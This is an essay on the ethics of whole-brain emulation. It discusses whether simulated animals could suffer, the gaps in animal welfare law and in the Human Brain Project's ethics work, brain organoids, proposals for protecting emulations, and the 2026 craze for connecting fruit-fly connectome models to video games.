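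| Don't stop an animal from showing pain unless it also has adequate pain relief. | A programmer could disconnect the simulated muscles and leave the pain circuits running. |
| Kill an animal that is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain. | Pausing the program would also end the pain, without deleting the mouse. |
| Inspect at least a third of users each year, and some of them without warning. | The program may be running on a rented computer in another country. |

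The rule on reuse limits how much one animal goes through in its life. A laboratory could obey it with an emulated mouse while the total amount of pain grew without limit, because each mouse restored from the saved state would be suffering for the first time. The simplest remedy would be to count every painful run as a procedure on a new animal, so that a laboratory planning 5,000 painful runs would have to justify using 5,000 mice.

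The laboratory might ask the committee to reduce that number because the emulation might feel nothing. Someone would then have to estimate the chance that it is sentient, and the laboratory would have an interest in a low estimate.

The third rule in the table would apply well to brain simulations, because an inspector could look at the model's pain circuits as well as the mouse's behaviour.

### The Human Brain Project's ethics programme

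A project can examine questions that the law leaves out, and the Human Brain Project made the fullest attempt so far. Stahl and colleagues report that in 2019 it had 116 partners in 19 countries and 12 subprojects. Four subprojects did neuroscience, six developed computing infrastructure, one handled management, and one, Ethics and Society, received about 3 per cent of the budget. If that share applied to the project's core funding of more than 400 million euros, Ethics and Society received at least 12 million euros over ten years.

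The subproject had four work packages:

- Foresight, which studied where the research might lead.
- Philosophy and neuroethics, which examined the concepts involved and new ethical questions.
- Public engagement, which consulted scientists, patients and the wider public.
- Ethics Support, which helped the project's members to comply with the law and to deal with other ethical problems.

Stahl and colleagues worked in Ethics Support, so they are describing their own programme. It developed after the project's first phase, when shortcomings in compliance led to a call for better management of ethics. They soon decided that imposing rules from above would not be enough for a project whose members ranged from animal researchers, who are used to ethics committees, to programmers, who may never have dealt with one.

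Interviews with the leaders of all the subprojects, followed by an online survey of every member, showed that people in different disciplines had different ideas of what ethics involved, and that occasional contact wasn't enough. The project's Ethics Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, suggested that each subproject have a representative, called an Ethics Rapporteur, who knew its work and could discuss problems with colleagues. Board members were paired with rapporteurs so that the board heard about new problems as the work went on. Over time, the board added experts on robotics and information systems.

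A separate survey on compliance also went to everyone who led a task. The European Commission held its own ethics reviews with outside experts, sometimes two or three times a year.

If the imaginary pain study had taken place inside the HBP, the compliance survey would probably have missed the emulated mouse, since it covered activities that the law regulates. But a rapporteur could have noticed the study and taken it to the Advisory Board. This is an advantage over an ordinary ethics committee, which sees only what the rules require researchers to submit. Still, it isn't clear that anyone could have stopped the study. Stahl and colleagues acknowledge unresolved questions about who had authority, how to enforce decisions when people disagreed, and what the sanctions should be.

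Most of the work they describe concerned more familiar problems, such as research on animals, human volunteers and human cells, and the EU's new data protection law, which took effect while the project was running. They also worked on dual use, the use of civilian research for military or security purposes. The results they mention include medical software designed to protect privacy, the appointment of a data protection officer, and continuing discussions about responsible dual use, but none concerns how to treat a simulation.

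The programme's underlying theory fits simulations badly. Stahl and colleagues draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it as a participant in a discussion. A decision to cut an emulated mouse's nerve would affect the mouse more than anyone if it could suffer, but it couldn't take part in the discussion. A live mouse can't either, but in a European laboratory a statute protects it and a designated vet advises on its welfare.

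### Whether a simulation could be a person

Stahl and colleagues describe ethical issues in the project ranging from well-understood matters, such as the protection of human volunteers, to "more speculative questions" about whether a brain simulation could achieve the status of a person. For the speculative questions, they cite a 2014 paper by the philosopher Daniel Lim.

Philosophers usually require more than sentience for personhood. On many accounts, a person is aware of herself as someone with a past and a future and can act for reasons. A mouse can presumably suffer without being a person in this sense. If a complete emulation of an adult human had experience, it would probably be a person.

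Personhood would change what a committee could allow. A large enough benefit can justify an experiment that hurts or kills a mouse, but researchers normally need a person's consent even for a harmless experiment, and the person can withdraw it. If a simulation were a person, using it without its consent would be wrong even if it felt no pain. Switching it off permanently at the end of the study might be killing someone. The researchers also could not get its consent to being created, because it would not exist until they started the program.

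The HBP never had a working copy of a human brain, so even a functionalist could consider a simulated person a remote prospect. "Speculative" was a fair description of personhood in the models that existed in 2019.

But the same description doesn't settle the question of suffering. A project that simulates rodent brains could produce a mouse that feels pain long before it produced a person. If it looks only for persons, it could overlook the case that is likely to come first. Stahl and colleagues' overview of the project's ethical issues includes personhood and the nature of consciousness, but not suffering in a simulated animal.

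### After the Human Brain Project

The HBP's ethics programme was part of the project, which ended in 2023, and never had authority over anyone outside it. A company such as Eon Systems had no rapporteurs to answer to, and the European Union's directive doesn't require a simulation project to appoint any.

The European Commission ran ethics checks on every proposal it had chosen to fund, so these checks didn't depend on the Human Brain Project. But Stahl and colleagues say this system follows the biomedical model, which was designed to protect human volunteers and animals. They also point out that ethics committees decide based on what their members already know. A committee of doctors and vets might approve a simulation without suspecting that anyone could object.

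It is hard to say how much European research lost when the programme ended. Stahl and colleagues admit they couldn't measure its effect because nobody knows how the project would have developed without it. They believe it succeeded in making ethics part of the project's daily work, but they also report that some researchers saw ethics as an obstacle, and that funding it left less money for science. A small laboratory could hardly afford a similar programme, but it could afford one rapporteur, who might be a staff member assigned to ask what a new model could feel.

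### The comparison with brain organoids

Scientists who work with brain organoids have discussed safeguards more openly. Organoids are small pieces of tissue, grown from human stem cells, that resemble part of a developing brain. Researchers use them to study disorders such as the brain damage caused by the Zika virus. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* (Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova, 2024) discusses a further plan to connect organoids to computers and train the tissue to process information.

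Hartung and colleagues describe the Baltimore Declaration, which supports this plan but calls for safeguards against organoids becoming conscious. It asks researchers to include ethics at every stage and to protect cell donors. The declaration is a call for action, not a law. Hartung and colleagues still consider it an open question how complex an organoid would have to be before anyone needed to worry.

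They say current evidence makes consciousness in organoids unlikely. The cells remain at a foetal stage, and the tissue lacks the organization of a whole brain and usually has no blood vessels. They also report an experiment called DishBrain, in which human neurons in a dish learned while connected to a simulated game. They describe the neurons as showing sentience, but learning a game doesn't show that the neurons felt anything.

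Presley, Samsa and Dubljević (2022) call some of the ethical concern about brain organoids unfounded. In *Media portrayal of ethical and social issues in brain organoid research*, they analysed 93 news items from 2013 to 2019 and found that journalists were preoccupied with artificial consciousness and with animals that might become more human after receiving organoids, but rarely discussed regulation or who owned the tissue. They warn that public fear can cost a field its funding, as they say happened with stem cells in the United States. Brain simulation could also lose funding if people believed that present models were in agony.

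Organoids get more attention than simulations partly because they are made of living human neurons that physically affect each other. A biological naturalist can therefore take the possibility of experience in an organoid more seriously than in any program, and integrated information theory doesn't rule it out. A functionalist might still worry more about a complete emulation of a mouse, which has the organization of an animal that can suffer, than about a piece of tissue with no body or senses.

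An organoid also differs from a simulation in that it begins with a donor. If the donor is alive and identifiable, American rules on human research apply to the use of the cells, and a committee may review the project. The committee's job is to protect the donor, but it at least learns that the organoid exists. Someone who builds a simulated cortex from public databases may never need a committee's review.

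Replacing animals with organoids could create the same difficulty as replacing them with emulations. Presley and colleagues mention a proposal called "comply or explain", under which scientists would use organoids instead of animals or explain why they couldn't. As organoids became more like brains, somebody would have to keep checking that they felt nothing.

### Chomanski's argument for competing protectors

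Chomanski asks whether emulations could trust the people in charge of protecting them if lawmakers decided to protect them. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, in which one being is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to refuse. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. A tenant with one possible landlord is more vulnerable than a tenant with twenty, but she is less vulnerable if the law limits when the landlord can evict her.

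An emulation would be extremely vulnerable by this definition. Its maker could erase it, change its mood, secretly copy it or alter the world around it. A small child depends on its parents almost as heavily but outgrows this. An emulated adult might remain this dependent for as long as it existed, without ever having agreed to it.

To test whether creating such a being would be wrong, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also put a device in the child that lets a man called Balthasar control its personality and feelings, or kill it, at any time. Balthasar could accept if everybody always acted justly, because he would never misuse the device, but accepting would be monstrous if everybody enjoyed cruelty. Real people are somewhere in between, and Chomanski concludes that whether we may create emulations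 depends largely on whether institutions stop people from abusing them.

Chomanski doubts that a single authority would do this well. The officials who licensed or inspected laboratories would have their own interests and gaps in their knowledge, like anyone else. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and reviews that found no workable way to measure how well research ethics committees protect people. Sandberg has suggested giving emulated people legal ownership of the hardware they run on, but Chomanski replies that somebody would still have to enforce that right. Voters could in theory hold the authorities to account, but he expects most voters to know and care too little about emulations.

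His alternative is competition. Emulated people who could work would earn money and could pay a firm to protect them. A firm that neglected its clients would lose them to a rival, and every badly treated emulation would be a possible new customer. Countries could compete in the same way if emulations were free to choose their citizenship. Protectors would have a financial reason to protect emulations even if they weren't kind.

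The argument so far gives a good reason not to rely on one overseer, but a much weaker reason to rely on a market. By Chomanski's own definition, having twenty protection firms makes an emulation less vulnerable only if it can reach them. The emulation's maker may control its messages, its wages and the computer it runs on. An emulation has to be able to contact other firms to change its protector, so somebody has to force the maker to let it communicate and leave. A protection firm could do that only if a court backed it or it had its own power over the maker, and the emulation would then depend on whoever held that power.

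Many emulations would also have no money. A new one would start without savings, and one damaged by a poor scan might never be able to work. Even a skilled emulation's wages could fall if its maker offered employers a thousand copies of it.

Chomanski also applies a stricter test to public bodies than to private ones. He faults ethics committees because nobody has shown that they work, but nobody has shown that competing protectors of emulations would work either, since there are none. Competition would protect emulations if they chose their protectors, but it could leave them less protected if the laboratories chose. Stahl and colleagues warn that when institutions pay outside companies for ethics reviews, the companies may have an incentive to approve too much. They also mention "jurisdiction hopping", in which researchers avoid a rule by working somewhere else. Moving a program to another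 country is much easier than moving a colony of mice.

### Animals that can't choose a protector

Chomanski concedes that his market would probably not work for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts or say which firm they prefer. This limitation is serious because laboratories will probably emulate animals before people. He has little confidence in extending the Animal Welfare Act to emulations, partly because the Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most.

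He suggests that other people could sue on an emulated animal's behalf and keep some of the damages. This would give them a reason to look for abuse and laboratories a reason to avoid it. He recognizes that people who profit from finding abused emulations might want some to exist, and suggests that companies selling liability insurance to laboratories could help limit this.

A lawsuit would still need a law that recognised the emulation as something a person could wrong. It would also need a standard of proof that didn't require showing that the emulation had suffered, which nobody can do at present. A court could instead ask whether the laboratory had taken a required precaution, such as blocking pain signals.

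The deterrent would also depend on access. Suppose that blocking an emulated mouse's pain costs 1,000 euros, that a court would award 50,000 euros if a laboratory failed to do it, and that outsiders have a 1 per cent chance of finding out. The laboratory would then expect to lose only 500 euros by leaving the pain on. If inspectors could examine its records and the chance of discovery rose to 10 per cent, the expected loss would be 5,000 euros, and blocking the pain would be the cheaper choice. (The figures are invented.)

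Lawsuits would therefore work better alongside public rules than in place of them. A law could require laboratories to record every painful run and let several independent organisations inspect the records and go to court. This would keep the most persuasive part of Chomanski's argument, since the animals' protection would not depend on a single body that might be lazy or captured by the industry. To avoid the problem with paid reviewers, laboratories should have no say in which organisation inspects them.

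## Whether the engineers have neglected the question

Laws and inspectors would matter less if the people who build brain simulations already took care over what they might be creating. Some critics say that builders neglect the question of whether simulations could have experiences. These critics could mean that builders never mention the possibility, that they mention it but leave it to others, or that they discuss it and then build what they would have built anyway. Evidence for one of these charges may not support the others. Silence isn't always a fault, since someone who simulates a single synapse has no duty to address publicly whether it has feelings.

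### Technical reports that leave the question out

The best evidence that engineers have been silent on the question is the 2025 review of the field. In the preface, Zanichelli and colleagues explain that it doesn't examine the ethics of emulation or questions about consciousness because it is a "primarily technical document". Engineering manuals don't usually discuss whether a project should go ahead, and the review also leaves out other large subjects, including much of the molecular biology of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues almost certainly knew about the problem, since they thank Sandberg for his help.

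But the review is more than a manual, since Zanichelli and colleagues wrote it partly for funders and hope it will attract new people to the field. They also mention that clinicians see emulation as a quick way to test psychiatric treatments. An accurate model of some conditions, including depression, might have to suffer. Newcomers could learn from the review how much it costs to map a neuron, but not that anyone has proposed rules for treating an emulated mouse. One sentence referring them to Sandberg or Birch would have been enough to tell them.

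In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher who had spent a year studying emulation finds it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer. The essay suggests using emulations for some experiments in mental health research and mentions that they might help explain consciousness. Anyone who shares this forecast has a reason to ask soon how such experiments would affect the emulation.

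### Markram on consciousness

Markram discussed consciousness in public, at least when others raised it. In *Did the Universe evolve the “Blue Brain Project” to become aware* (2012), Pallensen asked him whether Blue Brain would become self-aware. He replied that if consciousness emerged from a model with all the detail scientists can measure, they would understand how the brain gives rise to it, and if it didn't, they would know that "it takes more". He called this "very pragmatic".

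In this answer, Markram treats consciousness as the result of an experiment, much as Cotterill did with CyberChild. But the team would have had no test for whether consciousness had emerged. If it had, the experiment would have had a subject, perhaps for months before anyone noticed. Markram doesn't mention what the team would owe that subject. A few sentences in an interview are not a full account of his views, but they show that someone can think about consciousness in a model without thinking about duties to the model.

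At a conference in Montreal after the Human Brain Project had begun, Albert Gjedde, a former director of the brain imaging centre there, asked whether Markram would be allowed to turn off a simulated brain that had become conscious. According to The McGill Daily's *Simulating the human brain*, Markram answered that the rights of a future simulation were "a topic in the ethics part" of the project.

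Markram was delegating the question, but the project had an ethics programme that could take it on. Neuroscientists also wrote about consciousness with the philosophers. Dudai wrote with Evers, and Kotaleski and Pennartz each wrote with Farisco and Evers. Their papers refute the claim that scientists in the field never raised the question. The papers are mostly about whether a simulation could be conscious, how to recognise consciousness and what simulations are good for, with much less about how to treat a simulation. Stahl and colleagues' overview of the project's ethical issues left out suffering in simulated animals, so the programme seems to have missed part of the question Markram delegated.

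His forecasts make the delegation harder to assess. In 2012 he told Pallensen that a complete virtual brain was possible by around 2020 with enough funding. In Montreal he said that simulations would for now remain billions of times simpler than biology, and that technology would capture all the detail "in 100 years". A project leader can reasonably leave a simulated person's rights to a committee if the wait is a century, but with only eight years he should want the committee's answer before ordering the computer. A project that raises money on the shorter forecast should also use that forecast to plan its ethics.

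### The issues the Human Brain Project listed

The HBP's early public statements on ethics were mainly about people. The blogger Richard Baron looked at the list of ethical issues on its website in February 2013 and, in *Artificial brains* (2013), described them as concerning what people might do to one another once they knew in detail how brains work. Baron asked instead what would make the simulation itself a "moral client", so that it might be wrong to alter its thoughts or switch it off.

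Baron considered the objection that a simulated brain's fear would be fake because researchers had engineered it and no real danger had ever caused it. He thought this unlikely to settle the matter. If someone had kept a human brain alive in a vat for years and fed it false sensations, even a philosopher who believed that its thoughts had changed their meaning would hesitate to cut off its nutrients. Baron remained undecided about simulations, but he predicted that their makers might reproach themselves for turning one off and then take comfort in having kept the final file.

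Two years later, the project's spokesperson, Richard Walker, told the researcher Ivana Greguric in an interview (Greguric 2017, *Richard Walker, Human Brain Project*) that the models would "definitely simulate" the neural states that accompany consciousness in people and animals, such as synchronised activity across the brain. He didn't know how anyone would test whether this would make the models conscious, because the philosophical question was so big. He thought that in the end "we have to make a public judgment".

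Greguric later asked which ethical issues the project's committee had discussed. Walker named the privacy of medical data and the military use of research, and said employment was emerging as a third. He did not list consciousness in the models, though he had just said that they would reproduce the brain activity that accompanies it. These priorities were sensible, because hospitals had real patients whose records could leak, and the project's best model was a small patch of rat cortex. Leaving the question of consciousness to the public is less sensible. The public can decide how to treat a simulation only if it knows about the simulation, and only the project could have told people that its models raised the question.

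### Eon Systems and Carboncopies

Companies and foundations that want to emulate whole brains have more reason to discuss experience, and they do, but they don't always discuss the experience of the first animals they will copy. Wright reports in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that Eon Systems believes a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious. The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that it was "a category error" to infer experience from the simulation of a conscious system.

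If, as Eon believes, a perfect copy of a human brain would have a person's feelings, it is hard to see why a perfect copy of a mouse brain, the company's next target, wouldn't have a mouse's. A modeller who thinks that no simulation can feel at least has a consistent reason for ignoring the welfare of an emulated mouse, but Eon does not.

In its long account of its virtual fly, Eon Systems describes the technical limits frankly and promises a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads. The account doesn't discuss whether the fly or a later model could suffer, or what the company would do if one might suffer. Eon may have a welfare policy that it hasn't published. The omission would matter a great deal for a faithful emulation of a mouse, though it hardly matters for this fly, whose walking comes from ready-made controllers.

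The Carboncopies Foundation has gone further, at least in writing. In its *Ethics Framework*, it asks whether an emulation has moral status and who is responsible for its wellbeing, and insists on answers "before, not after, the technology matures". The published summary is a set of principles that commits the foundation to safety review and oversight in general terms, but not to specific measures such as blocking an emulated animal's pain signals or limiting the number of painful runs.

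Randal Koene of Carboncopies was already discussing the ethics of mind uploading in 2012, when Danaylov interviewed him for *Randal Koene on the Ethics of Mind Uploading*, and he has since identified an ethical problem in the engineering itself. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025), the summary of a talk, lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection among the ethical issues. Engineers might fit an emulated person as Blue Brain fitted its single cells, by making 1,000 versions and keeping the best. If the other 999 had slightly wrong memories or a tremor, a functionalist would have to ask whether the engineers had deleted 999 people. An ethics committee that saw only the finished emulation would not learn about the others, so a builder is much better placed than an outside ethicist to notice this problem.

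The Carboncopies Foundation's response to Eon's announcement, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, focused instead on accuracy and publicity. The foundation objected that the simulated body hides the brain model's errors, that Eon had bypassed peer review, and that exaggerated claims could destroy the field's credibility. These were the right objections to make about a model that was unlikely to suffer. They also show that the field is good at correcting exaggerated claims. Eon's claim drew a public rebuttal from Carboncopies and, The Transmitter reports, a critical preprint within two weeks. But if a laboratory ran a painful simulation without disclosing it, critics would have no claim to rebut.

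None of these builders describes anyone redesigning a simulation, running it less often or abandoning it because it might feel something. The charge that they talk without changing what they build is therefore the best supported of the three. But it is a criticism only if something needed changing, and probably very little did in the models that exist so far.

### How "just a simulation" becomes the default

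Sandberg fears that computational neuroscientists will slip into thinking "It is just a simulation, it cannot feel anything" without ever considering whether this is true. This habit worries him more than what builders publish, and he suggests several reasons why it is easy to fall into.

People who build a system tend to feel that they know all about it, but the fly model shows why this is an illusion. Its three rules would fit on a postcard, yet Shiu and colleagues still had to run the model to find out which neurons would respond to sugar. Someone who can't work out from the rules what the network will do is unlikely to be able to work out everything else about it from them.

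Another reason is workload. Treating a simulation as a possible subject creates forms, meetings and arguments that treating it as software avoids. If a researcher suggested at a planning meeting that the group keep a record of every painful run, her colleagues might have no philosophical objection but still resist, because they had a deadline and the extra work would take a week.

Sandberg also thinks that once people have come to see something as morally unimportant, changing their minds is painful, so many become motivated not to. To change its mind, a team that has already cut an emulated mouse's nerve 5,000 times would have to accept that it might have caused 5,000 injuries, and finding fault with the argument would be easier.

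This explanation is plausible, but Sandberg doesn't offer a survey to support it. A modeller who denies that simulations have experiences may have read Searle and agreed with him, rather than be avoiding work. Motives can also favour the opposite belief. A company that hopes to upload people has an interest in believing that uploads will be conscious, because few customers would pay to be replaced by something that feels nothing. A convenient belief may still be true, but its convenience is a reason to ask for the argument behind it.

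Sandberg asks modellers only to keep an open mind, gather more information, hedge against being wrong and avoid actions they might regret. A group could do most of this by writing down, before a project starts, why its members think the model can't suffer and which future changes to the model would make them reconsider.

### Fly brains in video games

In September 2026, many people outside neuroscience began running models of a fly's brain, mostly for fun. On 3 September the Janelia Research Campus, Google Research and their partners released MaleCNS, a free, downloadable connectome of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. It contains 166,691 neurons and 124.2 million synapses, according to Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026). Unlike FlyWire, it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers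 can trace a signal from the eye to the neurons that move a leg.

Two days later, Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student in computer science at Georgia Tech, showed a connectome-based model controlling a fly in the game Minecraft, according to Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026). Events in the game stimulated the model, and the model's activity influenced whether the fly flew, groomed or looked for food. At about the same time, Alex Wormuth, a software engineer at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, connected a model to Doom, a shooting game from 1993.

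PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* explains how Wormuth's version works:

1. The program converts each frame of the game into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals, and sends them to the model's light-sensing neurons.
2. Activity spreads through the network.
3. The program reads the activity of certain neurons as commands to move, turn or shoot.
4. When the player's character takes damage, the program sends a pulse to two dopamine neurons called PPL101. The pulse changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections to a neuron in the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain where it forms learned associations.

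PlayGround.ru calls the pulse a punishment. Qubit says the dopamine cells regulate hunger and aggression in living flies and serve as a learning signal in the model. Neither description shows that the pulse hurts the model, which lacks most of a living fly's internal states.

Still, Wormuth tried to add plasticity, which the 2024 fly model lacks, within days of the data's release. He warned that there was no evidence yet that the fly was learning to survive longer, and an earlier version had failed to form a conditioned response in tests. In Geekweek's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty*, he says the fly killed one enemy, but he doesn't think it understood that this was the aim.

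Others soon joined in. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) describes how Jessica Paquette connected a model to Super Mario 64, where Mario repeatedly jumped into a wall. She said that OpenAI's GPT Astra had written all of her code and that the project was "just for fun". People made simulated flies park cars, solve Rubik's cubes and slice kebabs. Wormuth gave a simulated fly 100 dollars to trade bitcoin. It saw the price chart through its simulated eyes, and the program stimulated 15 reward neurons when it made money and two neurons for unpleasant stimuli when it lost money. After a day it had gained a dollar.

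Some people found this disturbing. IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) joked that the game was not a bad place "to live out a nightmare scenario", and a Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the fly. According to Qubit, somebody felt so sorry for the flies that they built a fly heaven with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees.

Journalists who covered the episode generally assured readers that nothing was suffering. Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* compares the connectome to a metro map, which shows the lines and stations but not who is on the trains or what they feel. The comparison fits the file that Janelia released, but it fits the games less well, because running a simulation adds activity to the connectome, even if the person running it has to make up the timing. The article also calls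 it revealing that people given a digital nervous system sent it into battle, punished it for losing and then put it to work.

### Mineault's case and Webb's unease

Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, gave the fullest technical reply. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he enjoyed the stunts and welcomed the public interest, but said flatly that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains weren't conscious.

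He starts with what a connectome leaves out, such as how much current each synapse passes and how long the signal takes. Programmers have to borrow, guess or fit these values.

Mineault then looked at how the demonstrations worked when he could find their code. Most didn't contain a full loop in which the fly senses something, its brain processes it and its body responds. The creator of a fly that played Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music, said it was overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. The fly made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible program learned to turn the connectome's activity into good moves, or the training altered the connectome model itself. Mineault says that in such cases the connectome is "beside the point".

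This is a strong case against calling the flies uploads but a weaker one against experience, because an animal can feel without a working link between its senses and its muscles. A paralysed person, for example, can be in pain. Mineault shows that the flies' behaviour gives us no reason to think they feel anything, which removes viewers' main reason for pitying them. The conclusion that they feel nothing also depends on the missing internal states and other omissions that make the 2024 model a poor candidate for experience. Together these make his conclusion very likely, but the evidence about the loop may not last. Mineault calls a full loop in an intact connectome a research-grade problem, and the new map makes that problem easier to work on because it includes the nerve cord.

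Invented numbers can illustrate the stakes. If Wormuth's fly took ten hits a minute, it would take 432,000 in 30 days of continuous play. If each hit had a one-in-a-million chance of hurting it, the expected number of painful hits would be about 0.4. If 200 people ran similar games, the total would be about 86. Anyone who thinks real flies can suffer has more reason to worry about flypaper than about these games.

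The blogger Matt Webb agrees that the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, but he felt uneasy about the games. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) concludes that the connectome matters a little because it came from a living animal, and because there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from something like it. The lack of respect troubles him, and he asks what people will feel when the map comes from a cat or a human baby if they feel no respect for a map of a fly.

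Webb doesn't want anyone to stop the work. He points out that scientists have bred and killed many millions of fruit flies, and that he eats meat himself. He would like people to start practising respect, gratitude and even forgiveness in small ways, as he tries to stay grateful for the animals he eats.

His argument depends on a prediction about habits that may not be true. Most people who swat flies are kind to cats. They can do both because a cat looks, sounds and behaves so differently from a fly that nobody has to reason about it. Simulations would lack these obvious differences. A mouse connectome would be another download, run in the same kind of program, and people who had learned to think of the fly as "just a simulation" could easily say the same of the mouse. So Webb's worry is more convincing for simulations than for animals, and it fits Sandberg's account of how the habit forms.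 A prayer may not be the best remedy, though, because someone can feel grateful to an emulated mouse and still leave its pain signals on.

### When engineers can leave ethics to others

The best defence of builders who say little about experience is that it isn't their job. Knowing how to fit an ion channel model doesn't qualify anyone to judge functionalism, and a modeller who tried might reach the conclusion that suited her project. Outside ethicists have less to lose from an awkward answer. On this view, Markram was right to refer Gjedde's question to colleagues who worked on such issues full time, and Zanichelli and colleagues were right to focus on microscopes.

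The defence works only if somebody receives the question. Somebody received it in the Human Brain Project, although the programme concentrated on other matters. Zanichelli and colleagues referred the question onward without saying to whom. A small company or a hobbyist has no ethics department to refer it to, and the law doesn't require one.

It also fails when the ethicist depends on information that only the engineer has. For example, a modeller adjusting an emulated mouse might notice that the pain circuits stay active for hours after each simulated injury, and fix this as a numerical fault before publication. A philosopher who read the published paper wouldn't find out. Koene's discarded versions raise the same difficulty. The modeller could help in both cases without a theory of consciousness, but only if she knew that somebody would want to hear about them.

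The timing of ethical advice also matters. If ethicists first see a model when it is finished, the team has already decided whether to include pain, how many versions to make and whether to build in a safe way to stop a run. The ethicists' advice can then affect only how people use the model, and a team that has spent three years on it will be reluctant to start again. If nobody has to follow the advice, the division of labour may mainly protect the engineers from criticism.

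None of these failures did much harm with the fly models of 2026. Similar failures could do more harm with a mouse, whose connectome might spread just as quickly. Volunteers took two or three days to connect a fly model to a video game, and at least one of them had an AI write all the code. People who publish a mouse connectome should expect similar projects, and they can't count on a hobbyist to ask an ethicist before choosing which neurons to stimulate when the simulated mouse loses a game. The publishers could at least mark the pain pathways in the data and explain how to leave them out.
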